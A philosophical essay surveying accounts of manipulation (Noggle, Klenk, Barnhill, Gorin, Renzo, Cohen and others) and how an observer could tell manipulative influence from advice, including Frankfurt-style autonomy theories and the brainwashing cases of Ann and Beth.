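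According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept and emotions he doesn't share. This would condemn a candidate who quotes Scripture while doubting that God exists. It might also condemn a travel agent who hates hot weather but recommends Seville in July to a client who loves the heat. The agent could reply that she accepts the heat as a reason for her client to go, but the candidate could similarly say that he accepts Scripture as a reason for his voters.

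Whitfield's definition, which includes deniable methods, also belongs here because its baseline is what the influencer thinks the target already wants. He intends the definition to leave open whether the manipulation is wrong. His examples are political, such as a legislator who undermines an alliance between two colleagues so that each will need him as a partner.

Whitfield and Noggle disagree about a manipulator who wants someone to keep doing what she is already doing. Suppose a husband thinks his wife is inclined to stay with him, and he secretly encourages her fear of living alone to make sure she does. He isn't trying to make her want anything he thinks she doesn't already want, so Whitfield's definition doesn't seem to cover him. Noggle's does if the husband thinks her fear is exaggerated.

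### The sincere fanatic

A fanatic who spreads his sincere beliefs through fear is a hard case for Noggle's test. Noggle discusses a racist who incites racial fears and sincerely thinks other people ought to have them. He concludes that we can accuse this man of racism but not of manipulation, and that the man may be worse than someone who only pretends to be a racist. Noggle takes the same view of children who sulk because they really believe their wants matter more than other people's. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser, Noggle replied that an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying either.

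The test counts a fanatic as a manipulator, even if he is sincere about his cause, unless he also believes everything he tells people and thinks their fear is no greater than it should be. Suppose he warns his neighbours about a minority he believes to be dangerous, and shows them a photograph of a riot that he knows took place in another country. He thinks they should be afraid, but he knows he is giving them a false belief. Noggle says in a note that someone who creates a bad state of mind on the way to a good one is still manipulating, though perhaps justifiably.

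Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a milder case than the fanatic's. A speaker argues for a claim he believes is true and well supported, but leaves out one accurate piece of evidence because he suspects it would mislead his listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It may not count as manipulation on Noggle's test, because the speaker thinks he is keeping his listener from a false conclusion.

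Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks the fanatic's escape points to a deeper fault. He imagines a racist school principal who believes that a student from an oppressed group ought to fear the principal's group and submit to it without thinking. The principal speaks to her in a way meant to frighten her and stop her from thinking clearly. Noggle's test doesn't count this as manipulation, because the principal is moving her towards what he considers her ideal condition. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in an ideal state whenever they serve his interests. By this test, Egon never manipulates people, however much he deceives them for his own benefit.

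Werner objects that the more self-centred a person's idea of what is good for others becomes, the less the test can identify him as a manipulator. Egon is an extreme case, but milder ones are easy to find. For example, a salesman might know in his first week that most customers don't need the extended warranty, and persuade himself by the end of the year that they all do. He gives the same pitch throughout, but under the test it stops counting as manipulation once he believes it.

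The test can also classify good behaviour as manipulation. One day, out of professional habit, the principal explains something to the student helpfully and respectfully, even though he thinks that doing so is bad for her. The test implies that he is manipulating her, but Werner doubts that anyone would want to call it that.

Werner argues that an observer can't say the principal's ideal is really about his own power, rather than about what is good for the student, without judging the ideal on its merits. He compares it to a biography that claims to be about David Hume but describes the life of Aretha Franklin. A reader has to know something about Hume to see that the book isn't about him. An observer likewise has to know something about what is good for the student to see that the principal's ideal isn't an ideal for her, and the test was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

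### Joan's gifts

A different difficulty is that people may manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Kate Manne's in which a woman named Joan feels that some of her relatives neglect her, and she gives them lavish presents. It seems plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

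Noggle chose the influencer's point of view partly because he thought influencers are in a position to know whether they are manipulating someone. If Manne is right, they aren't always. A defender of Noggle can deny that Joan is manipulative, or he can say that her intention is unconscious. But if it is unconscious, she may not find it by examining her own motives, which is how Noggle hoped people would catch themselves. Her relatives might notice sooner than she does, especially if the gifts get bigger whenever they visit less often.

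Joan might pass Noggle's test even if she knew exactly what she was doing. She thinks her relatives neglect her, so she may well think that some guilt is appropriate. Whitfield's definition may not cover her either. A gift makes an intention deniable, but the definition also requires an intentional attempt, and it isn't clear that she is making one.

Marcia Baron proposes a weaker condition. The manipulator need only aim to get somebody to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he needn't be aware that he has that aim. Joan meets this condition if she wants attention and does whatever seems to get it, without considering how it influences people. So does a fanatic who repeats any frightening story he hears, but probably not one who checks his stories and corrects the false ones.

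Just as a reckless driver disregards the risk of a crash, a reckless influencer presumably disregards something like the risk that the target will act for bad reasons.

### Influence without care

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons to the target. He reaches this view through three kinds of counterexample to Noggle's account, which Klenk calls the trickery account.

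- Pressure. Mark is a horrible cook, and he tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. He doesn't seem to be trying to give her a faulty belief, desire or emotion.
- Hijacking. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives good arguments for protecting it, because she knows that voters care, and she wins office. Her voters are right to accept the arguments.
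- Paternalism. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat better and has no wish for them to choose badly.

Noggle could explain Mark as he explains Hansel, as someone who makes his own feelings weigh too heavily. But if Mark really would hurt himself, Carola may be right to give his threat great weight. Noggle's 2025 theory treats giving in to such pressure as a mistake of weak will. In the cafeteria case, Noggle could say that the manager knowingly lets the position of the food influence a choice to which it is irrelevant. Klenk answers that the manager accepts this influence as a side effect but doesn't aim at it.

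The politician is the hardest of the three for Noggle. Klenk points out that if we say her voters break a rule against acting on insincere influence, we come close to defining manipulation as an attempt to make people break a rule against being manipulated. He thinks the politician is the one who breaks a rule, because she would have used any argument that worked. The same seems true of James, who gives his cousin Jacques the strongest arguments for atheism in the hope that Jacques will kill himself. If James is an atheist too, he believes everything he says, and he may not count as a manipulator under Noggle's test.

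A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument. The influencer needn't care about the target's ultimate aims. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine but has no interest in what readers want from life.

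Klenk turns this into two conditions, and says an influencer who violates either is manipulating. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one he chose hadn't revealed reasons to the target. The second is that the method he chose does reveal reasons to her.

The second condition seems too strict. Suppose a teacher carefully chooses an explanation that she expects to clarify a theorem, but it confuses her pupil. Her method revealed no reasons, so she violates the condition, even though she cared whether the pupil understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Klenk's view in terms of disregard alone, which is probably the better version.

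The first condition has a different problem. It doesn't distinguish people who value reasons from people who merely find them useful. If the politician's voters are so alert that only good arguments move them, she would drop any argument that failed to reveal reasons, because it would lose her votes. She then satisfies the condition. Mark may satisfy it too, since a threat that gave Carola no reason to eat would be useless to him. Klenk clearly means to include both, and he says that a manipulator never aims to reveal reasons as a final end. But his first condition doesn't specify that the end must be final.

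### What an observer can measure

Klenk claims that his account makes manipulation easier to measure. Intentions are hard to establish, but his conditions concern what an influencer would have done in different circumstances, which researchers have ways to model. Roughly, they would look for cases in which the influencer could have used a method that reveals reasons but chose one that doesn't. Klenk leaves building an actual model to future work.

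Such a model would have to classify methods by whether they reveal reasons, and that depends on which reasons the target has. Telling Tonya that rents have doubled reveals a reason against the job if she will have to pay rent, but not if she is rich or her employer is providing a flat. This seems to be the same problem that the word "relevant" raised.

An observer can often tell whether an influencer took care without knowing what careful influence would have produced. A hospital inspector can find out whether a surgical team counted its sponges without knowing whether one was left inside the patient. Suppose two health agencies print the same picture on cigarette packets. The first tested its drafts by asking smokers what they understood about the risks, and dropped any draft that left them with an exaggerated idea. The second counted how many packets people bought and kept whichever picture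 cut sales the most. An inspector who reads the files can tell which agency took care without deciding whether any particular smoker would be better off quitting.

I think this reply is largely right, but attention to the target isn't enough to show care.

Evidence of care comes from how the influencer uses what he learns about the target, especially when informing the target might prevent the result he wants. Close attention alone isn't enough, since Iago studies Othello very closely. Suppose a surgeon asks her patient what worries him, and he says that he dreads a long recovery more than dying. If she then tells him that recovery takes six months, knowing that he may refuse the operation, that is good evidence of care. The inspector still needs to know something about what matters to the patient, but she can rely on what he told the surgeon. The same test can expose the cynical politician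 when she has to choose between an argument that informs her voters and one that wins their votes.

### The same influence with different verdicts

A smoker who sees the picture on the packet can't tell which agency printed it, and it has the same effect on her either way, but on Klenk's account only the second agency manipulates her. Noggle's test likewise gives different verdicts on two surgeons who say "survive" if one wants to calm an excessive fear and the other wants to hide a risk that she thinks the patient should worry about. Noggle regards this as a strength, because it allows him to separate counsel from manipulation when the technique is the same. Lying also depends on the speaker's state of mind, since if two people tell you that a shop is shut, only the one who believes it is open is lying.

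Tests that look at the influencer's mind are hard for an outsider to apply. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that it would be better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to set up a system of blame or punishment. He also notes that we are most likely to know this much about the thinking of friends and family, whom it is often least appropriate to blame or punish.

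Werner reports Manne's objection that this only moves the ignorance from the influencer to everyone else, including the target. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's standards to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and perhaps objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors may use nudges. Werner replies that "manipulation" would then have two meanings with no systematic link between them. Policymakers would also still have to find an objective standard for what is relevant to somebody else's decision.

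Some influencers may not have the kind of mind that these tests require. Small children often seem manipulative before they could form a view about anyone's ideal emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that make people buy more. It may settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The algorithm isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's test, because it has no opinion about what is ideal for the users. Klenk's account can include it, because it selects designs regardless of whether they reveal reasons. But a rainstorm also changes what people buy without any concern for their reasons, so a lack of concern can't be sufficient. One could instead look for carelessness in the designer, who chose the algorithm's measure of success.

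## Tests that ask whether the person was led away from their reasons or interests

A shopper who buys a third pair of headphones because of a cleverly arranged website may complain that she had no good reason to buy them, whatever the designer was thinking. The question in an interest-based test is likewise whether the influence led a person away from her reasons or her good. In principle, such a test could cover influence by algorithms and small children, although several of the philosophers who propose one also require an intention to influence. Whoever applies the test has to know something about the target's reasons or her good, and the main accounts differ in how much knowledge they require.

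### Responses that usually serve a person badly

In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's early view that manipulators move people away from ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Two of her cases show the view's appeal. A woman selling her house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window for much the same reason. Only the home seller seems to manipulate anyone, since the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

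However, Barnhill thinks the view counts too many cases as manipulation. In one of her invented examples, a president is unsure whether to approve torture and invade another country. His political adviser tells him that tough decisions will get him re-elected, and he approves both. The president now cares too much about his own interests and feels too little guilt, so he falls short of ideals that the adviser accepts. Yet Barnhill thinks the adviser has merely given him information and advice. She contrasts the adviser with a father who does manipulate his daughter, by making her feel guilty about a holiday in Brazil because he wants her to save her money. Both men upset the balance between guilt and self-interest, but the father does so at his daughter's expense.

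Barnhill argues that manipulation doesn't always make people act against their own interests. In one example, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. The nurse has manipulated him, even though the medicine is good for him. Barnhill therefore asks whether the person falls short of an ideal in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest". Letting flirting settle a medical question usually serves a person badly, even if it served this patient well.

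She adds a clause for unusual situations. Suppose a politician's cold dislike of people who went to a rival university normally helps him win. His adviser, who secretly works for the other side, stirs it up before a debate so that voters will notice it and desert him. The adviser manipulates him, because the dislike is likely to hurt him in this context.

To apply the main clause, an observer needs to know how a kind of response usually turns out, but not how it turned out for this patient. A doctor or a consumer agency might well know the usual outcome. The clause about context requires knowing more, such as who will be watching the debate and what they dislike.

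A difficulty with "typically" is that the same response can be described in several ways. The patient made a medical decision because of flirting, but he also did what a nurse urged him to do about his heart, which typically serves patients very well. Barnhill could reply that only the first description identifies a way of falling short of an ideal. This seems right, but an observer then has to know the ideals before applying "typically". In the draft, they are the manipulator's ideals. The 2014 version of her definition doesn't specify whose they are, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

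Barnhill's account does help with the idea of playing on a weakness, which was hard to apply without a view of the person's interests. She defines a weakness as a trait that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. A child with a broken arm doesn't exploit a weakness when she appeals to her parent's tenderness, because a parent who rushes to help doesn't fall short of any ideal, even if helping isn't in his self-interest. Some traits are weaknesses only in a situation that someone has arranged. For example, a member of Congress gives a speech full of obscure programmes and acronyms, then holds up a chart with a red line pointing down. It is usually sensible to accept a simple explanation of a confusing subject, but here the speaker created the confusion before offering the explanation.

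### Missing one's reasons

Jason Hanna proposed in 2015, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. He judges whether deliberation is worse by an objective standard, so a fanatic who frightens his neighbours manipulates them if their fear is unwarranted, even if he sincerely shares it. By the same test, the health agency behind the smoking warning does not manipulate smokers if they think better about the risks after seeing it. An observer can find out whether they do without knowing what is good for any of them.

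But whether someone's deliberation has been made worse depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a patient would panic if she heard that 10% of people die, would be complacent if she heard that 90% survive, and would think clearly if she heard both. A surgeon who mentions only survival makes her deliberation worse than if he had mentioned both, but perhaps better than if he had mentioned only death. Hanna's proposal also doesn't obviously cover Tonya's second friend, because he uses a nonrational means only if leaving out the free housing counts as one.

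Gorin's 2018 account can classify influence as manipulative even when the target reasons well. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Roughly, an influence tracks a person's reasons if it would have pushed her in another direction had her reasons been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct on a mild day, but holding it in a warm hand would show that it is stuck, even to someone who doesn't know the temperature. Similarly, researchers could offer an operation to patients with very different prospects and wishes. If the word "survive" made all of them more willing to accept, the researchers would know that the wording doesn't track reasons, without knowing what any one patient had most reason to do. Gorin's test therefore requires much less knowledge of a person's reasons or interests than Barnhill's or Hanna's.

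Cohen quotes a fuller definition of Gorin's, in which the use of means that don't reliably track reasons is only one of four ways to manipulate somebody. The other three depend on the influencer's state of mind:

- He believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates him.
- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act on some other consideration.

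Cohen thinks Gorin's definition covers too much. A friendly pat on the shoulder encourages a colleague whether or not she has reason to feel encouraged, and nobody would call it manipulation. He also gives two versions of a conversation about a party. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. In the second, David knows that Dina is interested in him, and he seeks her out to tell her the same thing. Cohen thinks David manipulates her in this version. An observer using only Gorin's definition couldn't tell that it matters who started the conversation.

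According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's effort to respond to her reasons, to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On this account, the manipulator relies on the target making that effort. Iago, for example, relies on Othello trying hard to find out whether Desdemona is faithful, because a husband who gave the matter less thought might have ignored the handkerchief.

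Under the clause about wrong reasons, an observer does not have to show that the target made the wrong choice. But the observer must know more about her mind, because the test depends on which consideration moved her and whether it should have. Tonya herself may not know whether she turned down the job because of the rents or because she was discouraged that afternoon.

### Pressure as a mistake

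Noggle's 2025 theory defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure makes her act from weakness of will, choosing what is easier at the moment over what she has better reason to do. Inducing a mistake is thus the common feature of trickery and pressure, which Rudinow's definition only joined with an "or".

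In the case of the nagging teenager, an observer would have to know how bad the nagging is for the parent. Suppose buying the phone is as bad for the parent as losing £300, and another month of nagging is as bad as losing £n. Giving in is a mistake only if n is less than 300. An observer can look up the price of the phone but has no easy way to find n. The teenager can also raise n by nagging more unpleasantly. Once n exceeds 300, the parent does better to give in, so the teenager no longer counts as manipulating him under the theory, even though the only change is that the nagging has become worse.

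Noggle could reply that past this point the nagging is more like coercion. He could also rely on the parent's own judgement, since people who give in to pressure often think at the time that they shouldn't, and an observer can ask them. But some people who give in don't think this. Cohen borrows a case from Barnhill in which your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you correctly judge that it is better to go than to disappoint them. You have made no mistake, yet your partner seems to have manipulated you.

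Barnhill agrees that this is manipulation but sets it aside as manipulation of a situation, in which the influencer changes the circumstances so that the ideal response is the one he wants. Noggle could set it aside too. But it is hard to say which cases belong in this category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when Irving threatens to withdraw his friendship, he also changes Tonya's options, and his threat seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him.

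Two more of Cohen's cases are meant to show that manipulation needn't lead people away from their reasons or interests. In the first, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, as his own values recommend. This may be good timing rather than manipulation. The second case is harder to dismiss. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D rather than A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, then to switch to C, and then to D, without revealing the plan. Gabby reasons well at every step and ends up with something she was always content to have.

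Gabby was indifferent between A and D, so Daphne could not have led her away from a preference. Defenders of interest-based tests could say that Gabby had an interest in knowing what Daphne was doing. But people presumably have that interest whenever somebody influences them secretly, so this reply would make their test close to a test for hidden influence.

### Which reasons?

All these accounts need a standard for what a person has reason to do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many. For instance, reasons may be objective or subjective, and moral or prudential (concerned with the person's own good). The encyclopedia concludes that accounts based on tracking reasons are difficult to evaluate until their defenders choose a standard.

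Suppose Nadia has inherited 20,000 pounds. She has planned for years to sail alone across the Atlantic, and she wants to spend the money on a boat. Her pension is nearly empty, and her life would go better overall if she put the money there. She also owes 20,000 pounds to a friend who supported her through an illness and now needs it back. Her uncle, who would miss her, plays on her fear of drowning until she gives up the boat and pays the money into her pension.

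Nadia's uncle has led her away from her reasons if they come from her own aims, but towards them if they come from her prudential good. If they come from morality, she should have repaid her friend, which she wasn't going to do, so he has moved her from one wrong choice to another.

Most people would probably say that Nadia's uncle manipulates her, whichever standard they prefer. Renzo can agree, because he counts people as manipulated even when they are led to do the right thing, if they do it for the wrong reason. If Nadia should save for her old age, she should do it because she will be old, not because her uncle has given her nightmares. But this verdict depends on how he frightened her, not on where the money went.

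The choice of standard matters more if the uncle is calm and truthful. Suppose he shows Nadia accurate figures about pensions and doesn't mention the debt, which has slipped her mind. If prudence is the standard, he has advised her well. If morality is the standard, he has kept quiet about the one fact that should have settled her decision. If her own aims are the standard, the figures were irrelevant, because she had already accepted that sailing would leave her poor.

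Counting a departure from any one of the three as manipulation would make much ordinary moral persuasion manipulative. Someone who honestly persuaded Nadia to repay her friend, for example, would be leading her away from both the boat and the pension. Requiring a departure from all three would excuse the uncle even when he frightens her, since the pension is good for her.

Barnhill chose to include self-interest in her definition of manipulation, so the president's adviser isn't a manipulator on her account. A critic who thinks the president had overwhelming moral reasons not to approve torture could answer that the adviser led him far from what he had most reason to do.

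### When the target is better off

A test based only on whether the target ended up worse off would miss manipulation by the surgeon, if the operation saves her patient's life, and by Irving, if he keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner. Barnhill uses "typically" to cover such cases. If Irving exaggerates how much Tonya's friends will despise her for going back, he makes her decide out of an inflated fear of scorn. People who decide that way usually act against their own interests, so he manipulates her even though she is safer.

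The surgeon's case is less straightforward. A patient whose decision depends on the word "survive" can be swayed by whoever chooses the wording, and that is usually a bad position to be in. But if surgeons nearly always choose the wording that leads to the right decision, patients who respond to a surgeon's wording usually do well. Whether this surgeon manipulates her patient would then depend on how other surgeons behave, and it seems odd that she could become a manipulator because her colleagues had become less honest.

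The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Renzo's argument that someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal still imposes an end on you, namely that you achieve it. You were free to give up the goal or pursue it another way. On this view, which doesn't depend on what usually happens, Irving wrongs Tonya even though she had resolved to do exactly what he makes her do.

*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, another workshop paper, questions whether people in such cases are better off at all. Its main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness. For instance, she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. The paper defends a "veto power" view of well-being, on which goods such as love and pleasure benefit a person only if she is willing to have them. She may be willing to have a good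 but unwilling to receive it in a particular way. For example, a single man may want to fall in love, but not with somebody his friends have deliberately seated next to him at dinner.

If this is right, many well-meaning manipulators do their targets no good, and the objection from benefit is weaker. But it is harder to believe that a surgeon did a patient no good when the patient is alive ten years later because the surgeon said "survive". The paper allows for last resorts, such as intervening when someone is severely depressed. Under this view, observers would also have to know not only whether the patient wanted the operation but also whether she was willing to be steered into it.

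### Disliking a choice

Observers judging whether someone acted against her interests may go by what they would have done themselves. Sarah Skwire made this complaint about Akerlof and Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks their approach shows contempt for the decisions of people who are poorer and of a lower social class than the authors.

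A woman may have good reasons to rent a washing machine by the week, even if she will eventually pay twice what it costs in a shop. She may know that no bank will lend her the money, that the nearest laundrette is a bus ride away, and that the rental company will take the machine back if she loses her job. An economist who doesn't know this might conclude that the company's advertisements had manipulated her. Sunstein, in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), objects to manipulation partly because it replaces the choices of people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information. An economist who tries to detect manipulation from the woman's choices is also an outsider, and is likely to lack the same information.

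None of the accounts implies that a bad choice proves manipulation. People make plenty of mistakes on their own, and on Noggle's theory manipulation requires somebody to induce the mistake. An investigator could therefore start by checking whether the influence affected the choice. If the company stopped advertising in half its towns and just as many people there went on renting, the advertisements probably didn't cause the woman's choice. This test would guard against the economist's first inference.

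Even if fewer people rented, the investigator would still have to decide whether the advertisements had misled customers or told them about something useful. He could ask the woman why she rented the machine and whether she would rent it again knowing the total price. Her answers may be mistaken, but they are better evidence of her reasons than the economist's surprise.

### Asking for less

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that manipulation has many associated features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting and jokes that she will fall back on it after enough counterexamples to her own account.

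Cohen's 2025 theory develops the idea. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies to a case according to how closely it resembles the clearest examples. What unites the examples is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor apt:

- an intention to influence the target in this mechanical way
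- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the target
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

Only one of the six directly concerns what the target wants. An observer who doesn't know whether Tonya would have liked the free housing can still notice that her second friend hid it, that he studied what would put her off, and that people don't expect this of a friend. These facts may be enough to place him near the manipulative end of the scale.

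It is hard to decide how much each feature counts. In the camping case, the partner acts openly but exploits your tenderness towards the children, and you didn't want to go. This kind of behaviour is also common in families. Two observers could agree on every feature and still disagree about whether it was manipulation. Cohen can accept this, since he denies that there is a clear boundary, but a regulator deciding whether to fine a company may need one. The other five features are also not entirely independent of the target's interests, as the nutrition label example showed for vulnerabilities.

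Cohen's concept is also very broad. It includes calming someone's insecurities by nonrational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people can use the word this way, but objects that they usually call something manipulation partly to criticise it. Anyone who adopts the broad use still has to explain what makes some cases wrong.

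Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. Most philosophers, she reports, think they can define what makes it wrong without mentioning any other wrong. If Gibert is correct, we could often ask which right an influence infringed without asking whether it was manipulative. A surgeon who hides a serious risk, for instance, infringes her patient's right to give informed consent. To establish this, we need to know what she told him and what surgeons must disclose, which may be easier to find out than what he had most reason to do.

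Gibert's approach works only if every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes some right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we should have separate grounds for believing in that right. Sunstein has proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, but Gibert couldn't use it because it isn't independent of manipulation.

Tonya's second friend is a hard case for her. He didn't lie to Tonya or threaten her, and people don't generally have a right to hear every fact that bears on their decisions. If he were a recruitment agent working for Tonya, she would plausibly have a right to hear about the housing. As her friend, he may owe her the same information, but only because he knows it would matter to her.

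## Autonomy and the question of which wants are a person's own

Tonya might care about her work far more than is good for her, and a friend can know how much she cares about it without having an opinion on how she ought to live. So perhaps an observer can identify manipulation by asking only which wants are a person's own, and not what is good for her. Manipulating someone would then mean getting her to act on a want that isn't her own.

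This idea relies on a theory of autonomy, which means governing oneself by wants and values that are one's own. On many such theories, an autonomous person can want something immoral or bad for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls these theories content-neutral and cites their protection against paternalistic interference as an advantage. For instance, the economist who disapproves of renting a washing machine by the week would no longer have to judge whether renting is sensible, only whether the woman's wish to rent is her own.

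It is hard to tell which wants are a person's own, because everyone's wants are shaped by something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why, and about what separates influences that undermine self-government from those that merely contribute to it.

### The unwilling addict

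Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known theory of which wants are a person's own in 1971. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain it using its main example, a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take heroin, and he also wants to stay clean. Frankfurt calls both of these first-order desires because they are desires to do something. Whichever one moves the addict to act is his will. A dog could be similarly torn between wanting a sausage and fearing its owner.

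Unlike the dog, Leo also has desires about his desires, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires. If he wants a particular first-order desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. People can have second-order desires without such volitions. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take any.

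Leo's second-order volition is for his desire to stay clean to determine what he does. His desire for heroin is stronger, and he takes it. Frankfurt thinks Leo can then meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own and that he took the drug against his will.

Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with two others. One is a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which desire moves him. The other is delighted with his addiction. He would crave heroin even if he weren't delighted, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But Frankfurt says he still takes it "freely and of his own free will", because he wants this desire to move him. The philosopher Scanlon notes that a desire could be ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, and not only because we control it. In that sense, the delighted addict's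 craving seems to be his even though he can't control it.

The theory handles the case of a dealer who waits outside Leo's clinic and lets him see a bag of heroin well, because the dealer gets Leo to act on a desire that Leo disowns. An observer can tell this without judging whether heroin is bad for Leo, and could ask him on his way into the clinic which desire he wants to act on. The theory does less well with Irving, who keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner by strengthening the desire that she wants to act on.

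### Why stop at the second order?

Frankfurt (2005) later explained that higher-order desires are possible because people can step back from what is going on in their minds and approve or disapprove of what they find. That judgment is also going on in their minds, so they can step back from it too.

Ines, for example, wants to be an engineer. Her family brought her up to think that ambition is ugly in a woman, and she wishes it didn't motivate her. On Frankfurt's theory, her ambition is then no more her own than Leo's craving is his, so a teacher who coaxes her into applying for an engineering course gets her to act on a want that isn't hers. Many people would say instead that her shame isn't her own. To say this in Frankfurt's terms, we would need a third-order desire, such as a wish that shame didn't determine which of her desires she approves of, but someone could then ask whether she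 approves of that wish.

Frankfurt originally answered that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's 1975 objection that calling the commitment decisive just means arbitrarily forbidding further questions. Frankfurt later admitted that his account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's two later attempts do stop the regress but fail as accounts of what makes someone a person.

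The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers what else could stop the regress. Stopping it would take an attitude that nobody could step back from and disown, and the only plausible candidate is the desire to govern oneself. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it also lies behind what she does when manipulated, so it can't help anyone tell manipulated actions from autonomous ones.

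Frankfurt later suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in changing anything about it. This stops the regress, because being satisfied is not another desire. But a competent manipulator leaves people satisfied in this sense. By the time Othello kills Desdemona, he thinks a wronged husband ought to do what he is doing, and he has no wish to be less vengeful.

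### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele tells a story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth, and a dean who has Beth brainwashed. Ann works twelve hours a day because, after years of thinking about how to live, she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but likes her evenings free, and the dean wants her to write more articles. While she sleeps, psychologists he has hired remove the values that compete with work and give her a copy of Ann's. She wakes up eager to get to her desk, and when she examines her new enthusiasm, she heartily approves of it.

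Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Frankfurt's theory can't distinguish them, since it depends only on how a person's desires are arranged now, and the two women's desires are arranged alike. Adding requirements about a person's present state doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that somebody could tamper with a person's brain so thoroughly that all her endorsements responded well to reasons. Frankfurt accepted such results because he thought it doesn't matter how people came by the desires they identify with.

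Anyone who wants to use the theory as a test for manipulation can't accept this so easily, because the test would then miss manipulators who also get a person to stop objecting to the want. The dealer fails the test because Leo still hates his craving, but he would pass if he had spent a year talking Leo out of hating it.

Beth's case is far from ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "global manipulation" for reprogramming most or all of a person's mental states at once, and notes that few philosophers have explored how it relates to guilt trips and nagging. But the same problem has more ordinary versions. A husband might spend ten years persuading his wife that her friends are shallow and that she is happier without them. If he succeeds, she agrees with him and is glad that she does.

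### Adding a history

The usual fix is to require that a want have the right history as well as the person's approval. In the 1970s and 1980s, Gerald Dworkin required what he called procedural independence, meaning that a person's approval of her desires makes them hers only if nobody has subverted the reflection that led to it. He included hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and manipulation among the things that could subvert it.

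John Christman's version puts more weight on how the person herself would react to the way her desire developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formulations. Both also require that the person be competent at reflection. In 1991, he held that a desire is authentically someone's if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. In 2009, he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how it arose, meaning that she would judge it negatively or have a negative emotional reaction to it.

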